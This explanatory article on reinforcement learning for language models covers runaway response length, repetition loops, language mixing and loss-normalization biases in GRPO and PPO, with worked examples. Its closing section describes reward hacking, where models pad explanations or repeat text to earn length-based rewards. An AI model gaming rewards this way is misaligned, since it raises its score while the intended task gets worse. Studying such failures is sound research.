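# Runaway length, repetition loops and unreadable reasoning in reinforcement learning for language models

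## What happens to a model's reasoning text during long reinforcement-learning runs?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system makes an attempt, a scoring rule grades it, and an update makes highly graded attempts more likely. Developers use it to improve large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, at mathematics, programming and other subjects where a computer can check the answer. Models trained this way write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers call that text the chain of thought.

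The chain of thought usually gets longer as training continues, and accuracy often rises with it. In some runs, though, the text grows far longer than the problems need, gets stuck in loops, switches between languages or becomes impossible for a person to follow. Developers still run into these problems in late 2026. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on NVIDIA models that carry out tasks by running code and calling tools, records 153 runaway loops in 776 attempts at one set of banking tasks. After a further stage of training, the count fell to one.

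### The training loop

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The training loop usually runs as follows.

1. The training program gives the model a question with a known answer, such as a problem from a mathematics competition.
2. The model writes several complete responses to that question. Each response is a rollout. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so the rollouts differ.
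3. A rollout normally ends when the model emits an end-of-sequence token, the special token that stops a response. If the rollout reaches a fixed maximum number of tokens first, the program cuts it off. This is truncation.
4. An automatic checker compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the submitted code against test cases, and assigns a reward. Researchers call this a verifiable reward. A truncated response usually has no final answer in it, so it normally scores as wrong.
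5. The program converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each response did than expected.
6. An update changes the model so that the tokens of responses with a positive advantage become more likely, and those of responses with a negative advantage less likely. The loop then starts again with new questions.

Methods differ mainly in how they compute the advantage. Many reasoning models use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response with the others in its group. For a group of *G* responses with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of response *i* is its reward minus the group mean, *m*, divided by the group's standard deviation, *s*:

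$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Suppose the model writes 16 responses and 4 are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one response is correct, its advantage rises to about +3.87, so a rare success has a strong effect on the model. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

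The advantage applies to the response as a whole. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, pointed out in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that a correct answer therefore earns credit for every token before it, including tangents and dead ends. Because the checker does not evaluate the reasoning, a wandering solution gets the same reward as a tidy one if both end in the same correct answer.

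### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run

The training run for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, brought wide attention to these changes. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had been trained to predict text but not yet fine-tuned on worked examples, and applied GRPO to it directly, an approach called zero RL. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to the right format, which chiefly meant putting the reasoning between a pair of tags. The team deliberately did not constrain what the reasoning between the tags looked like.

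Training lasted 10,400 steps. Each step used 512 responses, 16 to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million over the run. GRPO penalizes drift away from a reference copy of the model. The team replaced that copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift but did not hold the model near its starting point. The maximum response length was 32,768 tokens until about step 8,200 and 65,536 tokens after that.

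Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and average response length rose throughout training. The article gives two explanations for the longer responses that are hard to reconcile. Its main text calls the growth "driven only by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications", but its methods section reports a substantial jump in both length and performance at step 8,200 and attributes the jump to the higher token limit. Intrinsic adaptation alone could explain the long rise under a fixed limit but not the jump, because raising the limit is an external modification.

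The wording of the responses changed too. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* counts occurrences of ten words, chosen by three people, that suggest the model is reconsidering something, including "wait", "mistake", "however" and "verify". The count rose five- to seven-fold over the run. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. In one response from a partly trained version, the model interrupts an algebra problem with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and starts again.

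In the supplement, the DeepSeek team interprets the late spikes as a sign that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages. The higher token limit could instead explain the spikes, since they begin at nearly the same point as the increase and a response with twice the room can fit more restarts. This is an inference from the timing that the DeepSeek team does not make. A second run that kept the old limit past step 8,200 would help distinguish between the two explanations.

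Word counts are also a rough guide to what a model is doing. Longer responses contain more of almost every word, and a model can check its work without using any of the counted words. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied zero RL to ten open models from several families. In one of these models, DeepSeek-Math-7B, words such as "wait" and "recheck" stayed rare throughout training, but when the researchers had GPT-4o label the reasoning, they found a clear increase in behaviours such as verification and backtracking.

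DeepSeek's model card, the description that accompanies the downloadable model, lists "endless repetition, poor readability, and language mixing" as drawbacks of its run. The *Nature* article mentions only poor readability and language mixing. The card doesn't give rates for these faults, which were probably intermittent. In a Hugging Face thread titled *readability and language mixing issues*, the user unakar described many samples as quite normal, while another user reported mixed languages. This evidence is thin, but it suggests that a handful of samples can miss the problem.

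### Four different faults

Excessive length is a fourth problem, in addition to the three DeepSeek lists. It needs the most careful definition because long reasoning is often useful. In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses grew from around 300 tokens to over 1,200 in 80 training iterations, while its accuracy more than tripled. The Nemotron report also states that length is not a defect in itself, since a model working with tools uses much of its text to run code and read the results.

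**Length blowup** occurs when a model's reasoning gets longer with little or no gain in accuracy. For example, a model works out that 17 × 24 is 408, then checks it by long multiplication, by factoring, by rounding and correcting, and by long multiplication again. Each check is sound and easy to read, but the answer was right the first time. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, still overthinks simple questions.

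**A repetition loop** is a stretch in which the model repeats the same or nearly the same text without progress, often until it reaches the token limit. An example is "So x = 4. Let me check. So x = 4. Let me check." *Right On Q* (2026), a study of models compressed to run on less memory, counts a response as looping if one unit of text repeats about eight or more times in a row, or if the stuck stretch runs for about 1,000 characters or more. Repeats with small changes, such as a counter going up, still count. Redoing a derivation in different words does not, even if it is unproductive.

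*Circular Reasoning* (2026) defines looping more broadly, to include going round the same argument, and warns that filters that look for repeated phrases miss these loops. The narrower definition is easier to apply consistently, but under it some circular reasoning counts as length blowup.

**Language mixing** is switching between languages within a response, or reasoning in a language other than the question's. A model might answer an English question about dice with "There are 12 favourable cases out of 36, 所以概率是 1/3." The Chinese words mean "so the probability is". The reasoning is correct and compact, and someone who reads both languages can follow it easily.

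**Unreadable text** is reasoning that a person cannot follow even when they know every word in it. An invented example is "carry folds under seven, ledger flips, hence stays, 42". The text may be nonsense, or it may be a shorthand that still leads to correct answers, and a reader cannot easily tell which.

Any of the four can appear alone or with others. The multiplication example is long but clear. A loop can consist of perfect English, and it does not need a long response. *LoopGuard* (2026), which studies how loops sustain themselves during generation, cut every response off at 2,500 tokens and still found loops. When Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, an older and weaker model, many of its responses reached the token limit, and the researchers found "incoherent, mixed-language gibberish" when they read them.

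### Measures that tell the faults apart

Papers most often plot average response length, but it is a poor guide to which fault is present because it rises both when a model reasons more and when it gets stuck. It can also fail to reveal a runaway process. In work with tools, a model produces its text over many separate calls, and the Nemotron report found that a model that fails to stop makes more calls of ordinary length. The average per call stays steady until late in the failure, while the total for the task climbs. On the banking tasks, that total was 35,173 tokens per attempt before the extra training and 13,669 after it.

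Zeng and colleagues therefore tracked two more quantities. One is the share of responses that hit the token limit. They call this the clip ratio, but "truncation share" is clearer because "clip ratio" is also the name of an unrelated setting in GRPO. The other is the average stopped length, which is the average length of only the responses that ended normally.

The overall mean length is (1 − *c*) × *S* + *c* × *L*, where *c* is the share of responses truncated at the limit, *S* is the average length of those that stopped before it, and *L* is the limit, for example 16,000 tokens. Different combinations of *c* and *S* can give the same mean, so both are needed.

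| Checkpoint | Responses that stopped normally | Average stopped length | Truncated responses | Overall mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 98 | 1,000 | 2 | 1,300 |
| Later, case A | 90 | 1,000 | 10 | 2,500 |
| Later, case B | 98 | 2,224 | 2 | 2,500 |

A chart of mean length would show the same rise in both cases. In case A, normal responses have not changed, but eight more responses out of 100 hit the length limit, and that alone nearly doubles the mean. In case B, normal responses are more than twice as long.

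Zeng and colleagues found that when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which can handle only about 4,000 tokens at a time, the average length of responses that finished on their own barely changed. The swings in its overall mean length came mostly from changes in the share of responses that were cut off. In most of their other models, finished responses grew steadily longer, and fewer than 5% of all responses were cut off.

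Stopped length also has a flaw: it leaves out the longest responses, so it understates how much a model writes when many useful solutions do not fit under the limit. If a developer then raises the limit and those solutions finish, stopped length rises even though the model has not changed.

The truncation share can also warn of unstable training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a large comparison of training recipes, found that with 768 responses per batch, training typically became unstable when 10–15% of responses hit the limit, and did not recover without intervention. In the more stable runs on an 8-billion-parameter model, the share stayed below 5% for over 90% of training. With a larger batch of 2,048, training remained stable at shares of up to about 7%. These figures are correlations from one group's set-up, so they are more useful as warning thresholds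 than as general rules. A low truncation share also doesn't guarantee that training will keep going well. In *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which trained models without checking their answers, one model's accuracy rose as its truncation share fell, then collapsed as training continued.

Neither number reveals why a response hit the limit. It may have been a good solution that ran out of room, or it may have been looping. Repetition scores help here. A simple one, which *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) uses, counts short runs of words:

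$$\text{Repetition-}n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-word sequences}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-word sequences}}$$

A response consisting of "so x is four" written eight times has 31 two-word sequences but only 4 different ones, so it scores 0.87. A text that never repeats a pair of words scores 0. LoopGuard flags only responses that use few distinct tokens, shrink a great deal under ordinary file compression, and run close to the token limit.

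Length distorts all of these scores. Common words and phrases recur in any long text, so the proportion of new ones falls even when nothing has gone wrong. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) tried three definitions of looping and found that each mostly tracked response length, with correlations from 0.44 to 0.95. Dividing by length did not remove this dependence. The study dropped its finding that fine-tuning had made a model loop 29 times less, because the whole effect came from length. Comparing responses of similar length avoids the problem.

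In the same study, a penalty on repeated text suppressed the loops in both the original model and the fine-tuned one. The original model's score barely fell, but the fine-tuned model's fell by 9.7 percentage points, apparently because some of its repeated passages were part of its reasoning.

A program can measure language mixing by counting the share of words in the intended language, and DeepSeek later built a reward on that count. Unreadable text is harder to detect because none of these numbers measures whether a person can follow the argument. Zeng and colleagues noticed a problem with Mistral-7B from its high truncation share, but they identified the problem by reading the responses.

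### The jump at step 8,200, again

The published length curve for R1-Zero is a plain average over the training questions, so it has the weakness that the table illustrates. Raising the token limit could also have raised this average. A response stuck in a loop runs until it reaches the limit, so after step 8,200 it would have counted as 65,536 tokens instead of 32,768. If 5% of responses were looping (a figure chosen only for illustration), the mean would have risen by about 1,600 tokens with no change in the model.

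*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tested other models after training and raised the limit from about 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. The share of truncated responses hardly changed, so most of the responses cut off at the lower limit were not about to finish.

Still, loops cannot fully explain the jump in R1-Zero's response length, because its performance jumped at the same step and longer loops do not produce correct answers. At least some responses probably used the extra room to reach an answer, and further training then reinforced them. The share of responses cut off just before and just after the change would show how much of the added length was reasoning and how much was text that never ended.

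## Why do responses grow longer as training goes on?

There are two main explanations, and both can hold in the same run. One is that models get more answers right when they check their work or try a second method, so training reinforces these longer responses. The other is that the training objective, the formula that turns rewards into updates, favours longer responses even when the extra text doesn't increase the reward.

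The explanations lead to different predictions. If responses grow because extra length helps, correct answers should get longer, and the growth should slow once accuracy levels off. If the training objective causes the growth, wrong answers can get longer too, the growth can continue after accuracy levels off, and changing the objective's formula should change the growth.

### Does the extra length help?

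Some of the added text probably helps the model answer correctly. Accuracy rose along with length in both R1-Zero and DeepSeek-Math-7B, but neither run shows how much of the added text was needed for the gains.

Phrases such as "wait" are weaker evidence. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 competition problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that R1-Zero started from, and found that it already wrote "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's responses to the same problems contained reflection more often, but the reflection did not necessarily come with higher accuracy.

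Wrong answers also tend to be longer than right ones. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) measured this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's responses. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, its correct answers averaged 3,518 tokens and its wrong answers 11,519. On AIME 2024, the averages were 7,462 and 14,269. This does not prove that extra reasoning causes mistakes, because hard problems lead to both longer responses and more errors. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question would be fairer.

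The same team also trained the model further on only eight problems, with no reward for brevity. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method that GRPO simplifies. Average length on MATH-500 fell from 4,842 to 1,965 tokens, and accuracy fell from 84.2% to 81.0%. On AIME 2024, length fell from 12,104 to 6,752 tokens and accuracy from 32.5% to 30.0%, a difference of three responses out of 120. The team chose checkpoints that combined short responses with reasonable accuracy, so the figures show the method at its best. Even so, responses on MATH-500 lost well over half their length while accuracy fell by only about three percentage points.

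### Three ways to weight a token

If much of the text is dispensable, the objective is a natural suspect. A GRPO update tries to increase an average taken over all the tokens in a group of responses, and variants of the method take that average differently. (The loss is the same quantity with a minus sign.) Leaving out the penalty for drifting from a reference model, the three main versions are:

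$$\text{GRPO:}\quad \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{U_i}{n_i}$$

$$\text{Dr. GRPO:}\quad \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{\tilde{U}_i}{C}$$

$$\text{Token-level:}\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{G}U_i$$

Here *G* is the number of responses, *n*ᵢ is the number of tokens in response *i*, and *N* is the number of tokens in the whole group. *U*ᵢ adds up the contributions of all the tokens in response *i*. The contribution of a single token, ℓ, is

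$$\ell_{i,t}=\min\left(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\right)$$

The ratio ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and clipping removes the incentive to change that probability by more than a small margin ε at once. The advantage *A* determines whether training raises or lowers each token's probability, and the divisors in the three formulas above scale the strength of that effect.

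GRPO uses a sample-level loss, which averages within each response first so that every response counts equally. Liu and colleagues propose Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which divides by a constant *C*, such as the token limit, instead of by the response's length. Its advantage, marked with a tilde, is the reward minus the group mean, without the division by the standard deviation. The token-level loss from *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, divides by the total number of tokens in the group.

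Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO introduces a bias by dividing each response's update by its number of tokens. The standard formula for raising expected reward adds up the tokens' contributions without dividing. With GRPO's division, each token of a short right answer gets a bigger push than each token of a long one, which favours short responses. A long wrong answer, however, spreads its penalty over more tokens, so each token loses less probability, and training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones.

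### One group, worked through

For example, a group might contain two correct answers, of 500 and 2,000 tokens, and two wrong ones, of 500 and 8,000 tokens. Because half the answers are correct, GRPO's formula gives each correct answer an advantage of +1 and each wrong one an advantage of −1.

| Response | Advantage | Push on each token, sample-level | Share of total weight, sample-level | Share of total weight, token-level |
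|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 500 tokens | +1 | +1/500 | 25% | 4.5% |
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | +1 | +1/2,000 | 25% | 18.2% |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | −1 | −1/500 | 25% | 4.5% |
| Wrong, 8,000 tokens | −1 | −1/8,000 | 25% | 72.7% |

Under the sample-level loss, each token of the long wrong answer gets one sixteenth of the penalty on a token of the short wrong answer. Under the token-level loss, all 11,000 tokens count equally, so the long wrong answer has about 73% of the group's weight. Dr. GRPO gives each answer in this group the same share as the token-level loss does, but its divisor is fixed, so groups with more text have more influence overall.

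Fatemi and colleagues object that Liu's argument accounts only for the denominator. A longer response also has more terms in its sum, so the dilution affects each token but not the response as a whole. In the table, each wrong answer carries 25% of the weight under the sample-level loss.

Which of these matters depends on whether the unwanted habit recurs throughout a response or occurs only once. Suppose the model writes a useless "let me double-check" every 100 tokens. The phrase appears 5 times in the short wrong answer and 80 times in the long one, so its total penalty is the same in both. But if the model reaches a wrong result at token 500 and starts again instead of answering, that single choice gets one sixteenth of the penalty that the short response gets for stopping. So the bias should act most strongly on decisions to continue or stop. This is an inference from the arithmetic,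 and it narrows Liu's argument without refuting it.

### Removing the division

Liu and colleagues tested their argument on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model. They trained it on competition mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. In both runs, length at first rose along with reward. Under GRPO, length kept rising after the gains in reward had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited its growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, wrong answers were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO.

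The team saw a similar contrast in a version of Llama-3.2-3B with extra mathematical pretraining. GRPO made its responses both longer and more accurate, which looks like a model learning to reason at length, but the responses lengthened less with Dr. GRPO.

The early growth under Dr. GRPO suggests that some lengthening doesn't depend on the biased formula. The later growth under GRPO fits Liu's account well. Correcting the formula also seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied the same correction in runs trained only on right answers or only on wrong ones, and scores on two competition benchmarks fell by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

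The bias may have affected many early attempts to reproduce R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues inspected five open-source implementations of PPO, including one from Zeng's group, and all five divided the loss by response length, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried this division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

It is less clear whether this affected R1-Zero itself. The GRPO formula in the supplement by Guo and colleagues does not divide by response length, but it treats each response as a single unit, so it doesn't show how DeepSeek's code averaged over tokens.

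Liu's comparison cannot separate the effects of two changes, because Dr. GRPO drops both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, varied only the division by the standard deviation and found that it affects response length by itself.

### Wrong answers and the stop token

Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines a few numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. A well-formatted answer earned 0.1 and a correct one earned another 0.9. At first the model almost never solved a puzzle, so nearly all rewards were 0 or 0.1. In a group split evenly between those two rewards, the standard deviation is 0.05, and dividing by it makes every advantage 20 times larger. Responses lengthened faster and stayed longer with this division than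 without it.

To find out why, the researchers kept the division and ran the training two more times. In one run they set all negative advantages to zero, so the model learned only from its better responses, and length behaved much as it had without the division. In the other they kept only the negative advantages, and length climbed as it had with the division, which showed that the growth came from penalizing the worse responses.

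Their explanation is that penalizing a response also makes the model less likely to stop. A response that stops normally contains an end-of-sequence token, and a negative advantage lowers the probability of every token in the response, including that one. After enough penalties, the model continues writing after its answer. Fatemi and colleagues likewise prove that, under GRPO, making the end-of-sequence token less likely reduces the loss when the advantage is negative, and making it more likely reduces the loss when the advantage is positive.

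Much of the early growth in Park's run came after the answer, so it was not reasoning. It also did not improve accuracy. The 1.5-billion-parameter model finished with an average accuracy of 60% with the division and 85% without it, although a 3-billion-parameter model scored about the same either way.

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) found the same asymmetry with a simpler method. They sampled responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, raised the probability of the correct ones and, in some runs, lowered the probability of the wrong ones. When the model learned from correct responses alone, length stayed roughly constant. When it learned from both, its wrong responses first shortened and then grew substantially, while its correct responses grew slightly. GRPO produced the same pattern.

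Samineni and colleagues attribute the growth in length to spreading the advantage over the length of the response. That explains why wrong answers grow longer, but by itself it should have made correct answers shorter. A falling chance of ending the response at each token would lengthen both, so it is probably part of the explanation.

Mu and colleagues found less direct evidence for the same conclusion. They tested one model that had learned only from wrong answers and another that had learned only from right ones, capping responses at 8,192 tokens. On AIME 2024, the cap lowered the first model's score by 5.3 points and the second's by 3.8, which suggests that learning from wrong answers left the model more dependent on long responses. With the length bias removed, the drops were 4.9 and 3.7 points. Most of the difference between the models remained, so the division by length cannot be its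 only cause.

Training on wrong answers makes responses longer, but discarding those answers would reduce accuracy. In Samineni's experiment, the model that learned only from correct responses solved 53.6% of the Countdown test puzzles, compared with 65.9% for the model that learned from both correct and wrong responses and 71.4% for GRPO.

### Negative rewards in PPO

PPO can favour long wrong answers through a different calculation. Where GRPO compares responses within a group, PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward from the text so far. Each token's advantage depends on how that prediction changes afterwards. With *V* for the prediction and *r* for the reward, which is zero until the last token, the change at token *t* is

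$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

and the advantage is a fading sum of the changes from that token onward:

$$\hat{A}_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1}\lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

*T* is the length of the response. The parameter λ, often 0.95, discounts later changes, so it sets how far back from the end of the response the final result has an effect. λ is separate from γ, the usual discount on future rewards, which Fatemi and colleagues fix at 1.

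Suppose the prediction hardly moves until the end. Then only the last change matters. Call it *R*, the final reward minus the last prediction. The last token gets an advantage of *R*, the one before it λ*R*, the one before that λ²*R*, and so on. Adding these up and dividing by the length, as common PPO code does, gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\hat{A}_t=\frac{R}{T}\cdot\frac{1-\lambda^{T}}{1-\lambda}\approx\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

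With λ at 0.95, 1/(1 − λ) is 20. If *R* is −0.5, the advantages add up to about −10 whether the response is long or short. Averaged over 500 tokens this is −0.02, and over 8,000 tokens it is −0.00125, again one sixteenth. Nearly all of the penalty falls on the last hundred tokens, so most of the tokens in a long response receive almost no penalty. When *R* is positive, the same formula favours short responses. When λ is 1, the average is *R* at any length, and this effect of length disappears.

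The result depends on dividing by *T* as well as on λ. Without the division, the total would be the same for long and short responses. PPO therefore favors long wrong answers partly because of the bias that Liu and colleagues found in the code.

Fatemi and colleagues tested the prediction on four olympiad problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B never solved, even with extensive sampling. Every response received a reward of −0.5, but responses still grew longer during training, within a limit of 20,000 tokens. Because there were no correct answers to reinforce, this is some of the clearest evidence against the idea that length grows only because it helps.

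The run is weaker evidence about the mechanism. The loss fell as length rose, which the team calls direct evidence that minimizing the loss drives the growth. But the formula divides by length, so the loss would fall whenever responses got longer, whatever the reason. The derivation also assumes that *R* stays negative. If the value model learned to predict −0.5 exactly, *R* would be zero and the pressure toward longer responses would vanish. A second run without the division by length would be a better test.

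When the same team trained the model with GRPO on four unsolvable olympiad problems, responses instead collapsed to fewer than 80 tokens. Every advantage was zero, so only the penalty for drifting from the reference model affected training. The researchers suggest that short responses incur less of this penalty. Under GRPO, the pressure towards long wrong answers must therefore come from groups in which some responses score higher than others.

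PPO's usual penalty for drift may also limit response length. PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward at every token, so it accumulates over the response, whereas GRPO adds it to the loss separately. Guo and colleagues suggest that subtracting it at every token may implicitly penalize length and keep responses from growing. For example, if the penalty averaged 0.0001 per token, a 500-token response would lose 0.05 and an 8,000-token response would lose 0.8, almost the whole reward for a correct answer. If so, this could help explain why two PPO runs with different drift penalties show different growth.

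Researchers also disagree over which λ to use. Fatemi and colleagues recommend a value below 1, because at 1 the value model's errors build up with the length of the response. Guo and colleagues found that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO on mathematics problems when λ was 0.95, but nearly matched it when λ was 1.0. Lowering λ for stability may therefore reduce accuracy and, on problems the model cannot solve, encourage longer responses.

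### Conflicting results from DAPO and Ring-Zero

If dividing by length causes the growth, replacing the sample-level loss should restrain it. In DAPO's experiments it did. The team trained Qwen2.5-32B with responses of up to 20,480 tokens and found that the sample-level loss led to an "unhealthy increase" in length and in the randomness of the text. Very long responses often contained gibberish or repeated words, and the loss put too little weight on each of their tokens to suppress them. With the token-level loss, length grew more steadily. AIME 2024 accuracy rose by only one point, from 41% to 42%, and the team valued the change mainly for stability. (The recipe already penalized responses close to the token limit.)

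Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, report the reverse. They applied zero RL to models of up to a trillion parameters. On a 104-billion-parameter model, the token-level loss made responses much longer, while the sample-level loss kept their length flat. The team therefore trained with the token-level loss first, to draw out long reasoning, and later switched to the sample-level loss to stop the growth.

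Ring-Zero's token-level loss sums the contributions of all tokens without dividing by their number. Despite the different name, this is Dr. GRPO apart from a constant factor, the division by the standard deviation and a different form of clipping. Yet Liu and colleagues removed the division by length to restrain growth, Tang and colleagues removed it to encourage growth, and both got the effect they intended.

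One possible explanation is that the long responses were mostly wrong in one case and mostly right in the other. A token-level loss gives long responses more influence, and the reward determines whether they become more or less likely. In the worked group, the 8,000-token answer was wrong, so 73% of the weight went into making it less likely. If that answer had been correct and the 2,000-token answer wrong, the same 73% would have gone into making the long answer more likely. Under the sample-level loss, each token in the long answer would have received only one sixteenth of the weight of a token in the short correct answer, so growth would have been weak.

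The descriptions of the runs fit this. Gibberish and repeated words rarely end in a correct answer, so DAPO's longest responses were probably mostly wrong. Mu and colleagues cite a similar observation from DeepScaleR, where most responses over the limit were wrong or endlessly repetitive. Tang and colleagues, by contrast, chose the token-level loss so that long correct responses would have a stronger effect. In their main run, they also started with a limit of about 4,000 tokens and doubled it every 800 steps. The low initial limit keeps loops too short to dominate a group and gives the model time to improve before the limit rises.

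The stop token may add to the difference. Penalizing a wrong answer that ends normally makes the model less likely to stop, because the penalty also applies to the stop token. A truncated answer has no stop token, so its penalty falls entirely on tokens that continued the response. A token-level loss makes that penalty much larger, which should shorten responses in a run with many loops.

All of this is inference, and it depends on how many long responses were correct in each run. The runs also differed in model size, reward, clipping and treatment of overlong responses, any of which could have affected length. A direct test would be to train the same model separately with each loss, from the same starting point, and plot the lengths of right and wrong answers separately. If the explanation holds, the token-level loss should lengthen responses when long answers are correct more often than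 short ones, and shorten them when long answers are correct less often.

### Length inertia

In Ring-Zero, Tang and colleagues also tracked simple questions that the model already answered correctly at the first attempt. Its answers to these questions kept getting longer as training went on, which the team calls "length inertia". A difference in correctness cannot easily explain this growth, because there was no accuracy left to gain.

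They also compared limits of about 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. The higher limit nearly doubled the average response length but improved the reward only marginally. The team reports that responses lengthened across all problems, including the easy ones. Loops that ran to the new limit could account for part of the increase, but they would have to be common to double the average on their own. If the average was 8,000 tokens under the lower limit, half of all responses would have to run to the limit.

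Tang and colleagues explain the inertia as a shortcut in which the model writes more tokens to get a higher cumulative reward. This does not quite match their own reward, which gives a correct answer the same score at any length, although their token-level loss does give a longer response a larger effect on the update. An easy question also stops affecting the model directly once every response to it gets full marks.

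Length inertia more likely comes from the harder questions. A rare correct response to a hard question already gets a large advantage, and if the response is also long, a token-level loss increases its influence further. The model then learns to write long responses from problems where length helps, and because the same network answers every question, it also writes long responses to problems where length doesn't help. If so, length inertia would be a side effect of useful learning. Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it could be tested by training separate models on easy and hard questions.

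Their next stage of training made responses much shorter. They sampled several responses to each question from the trained model, kept the shortest correct one, had the model remove any parts it identified as redundant, and fine-tuned the original base model on the results. The trillion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 84.2% to 88.1%, and further reinforcement learning with the sample-level loss raised it to 92.5%.

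## How do models exploit rewards for length or format?

Some developers make the reward depend on output length, usually to encourage longer reasoning on hard problems or to limit how long outputs grow. Models trained this way have sometimes learned to get the extra reward by writing text that doesn't help solve the problem.

Researchers call this kind of exploitation reward hacking. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) define it as a model raising its training reward while the true objective falls. They trained a model to explain why a security policy had allowed or blocked a request. One version of the reward checked whether the cited reasons were enough to settle the decision, but not whether all of them were needed. The model learned to pad its list, in one case citing eight factors where three were enough. The training reward ended at 0.94,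 while an exact measure of explanation quality fell from 0.73 to 0.67.

### The cosine reward

In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) first trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, regardless of length. Both models had already learned to reason at length from another model's solutions. Their responses kept growing until many hit the limit of about 14,300 tokens, and accuracy dropped.

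The researchers then designed a "cosine reward" that depends on length as well as correctness. Correct answers score higher than wrong ones, and short correct answers score higher than long ones. Among wrong answers the order is reversed, so a long failure costs less than a short one. The aim was to make the model think longer when it was less likely to be right. For a response of length *L*, the reward is

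$$R(L)=r_L+\frac{1}{2}(r_0-r_L)\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

where *r*₀ is the reward at zero length, *r*_L is the reward as the length approaches the limit, and *L*_max is the limit. (The formula in the paper's appendix swaps the two end values. *AAPO* (2025), a paper on another training method, reuses the reward with the ends in the intended order.) In the main settings, the reward falls from +2 to +1 for correct answers and rises from −10 to 0 for wrong ones. Any response that reaches the limit gets −10.

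| Response length | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | +1.95 | −9.53 |
| 7,168 tokens (half the limit) | +1.50 | −5.00 |
| 12,000 tokens | +1.06 | −0.64 |
| 14,336 tokens (the limit) | −10 | −10 |

At first the cosine reward worked as intended. Llama's response length and training accuracy became more stable, and its benchmark scores improved. The conference version of the paper, *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2025), adds a test on the larger Qwen-2.5-32B. After 80 steps, that model averaged 46.9% on four benchmarks with the cosine reward and 45.1% with the plain one.

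### Why repetition paid

With enough training, Llama began to lengthen its responses to hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them, a behaviour that the reward can produce. Yeo and colleagues counted the word "alternatively" as a rough sign that the model was trying another approach, and found that it became less frequent.

1. The model gets a question that it cannot solve, so all its answers are wrong.
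2. A wrong answer of 2,000 tokens scores −9.53 and one of 12,000 tokens scores −0.64. The best-scoring failures are therefore the longest ones that still finish.
3. Training makes the tokens in those long failures more likely.
4. The bonus depends on the number of tokens and not on their content, so 10,000 tokens of repetition earn as much as 10,000 tokens of fresh attempts. Repetition is also easier to produce, since a model that has begun to repeat itself tends to continue.
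5. A response that reaches the limit scores −10, so training favours repetition that stops in time.

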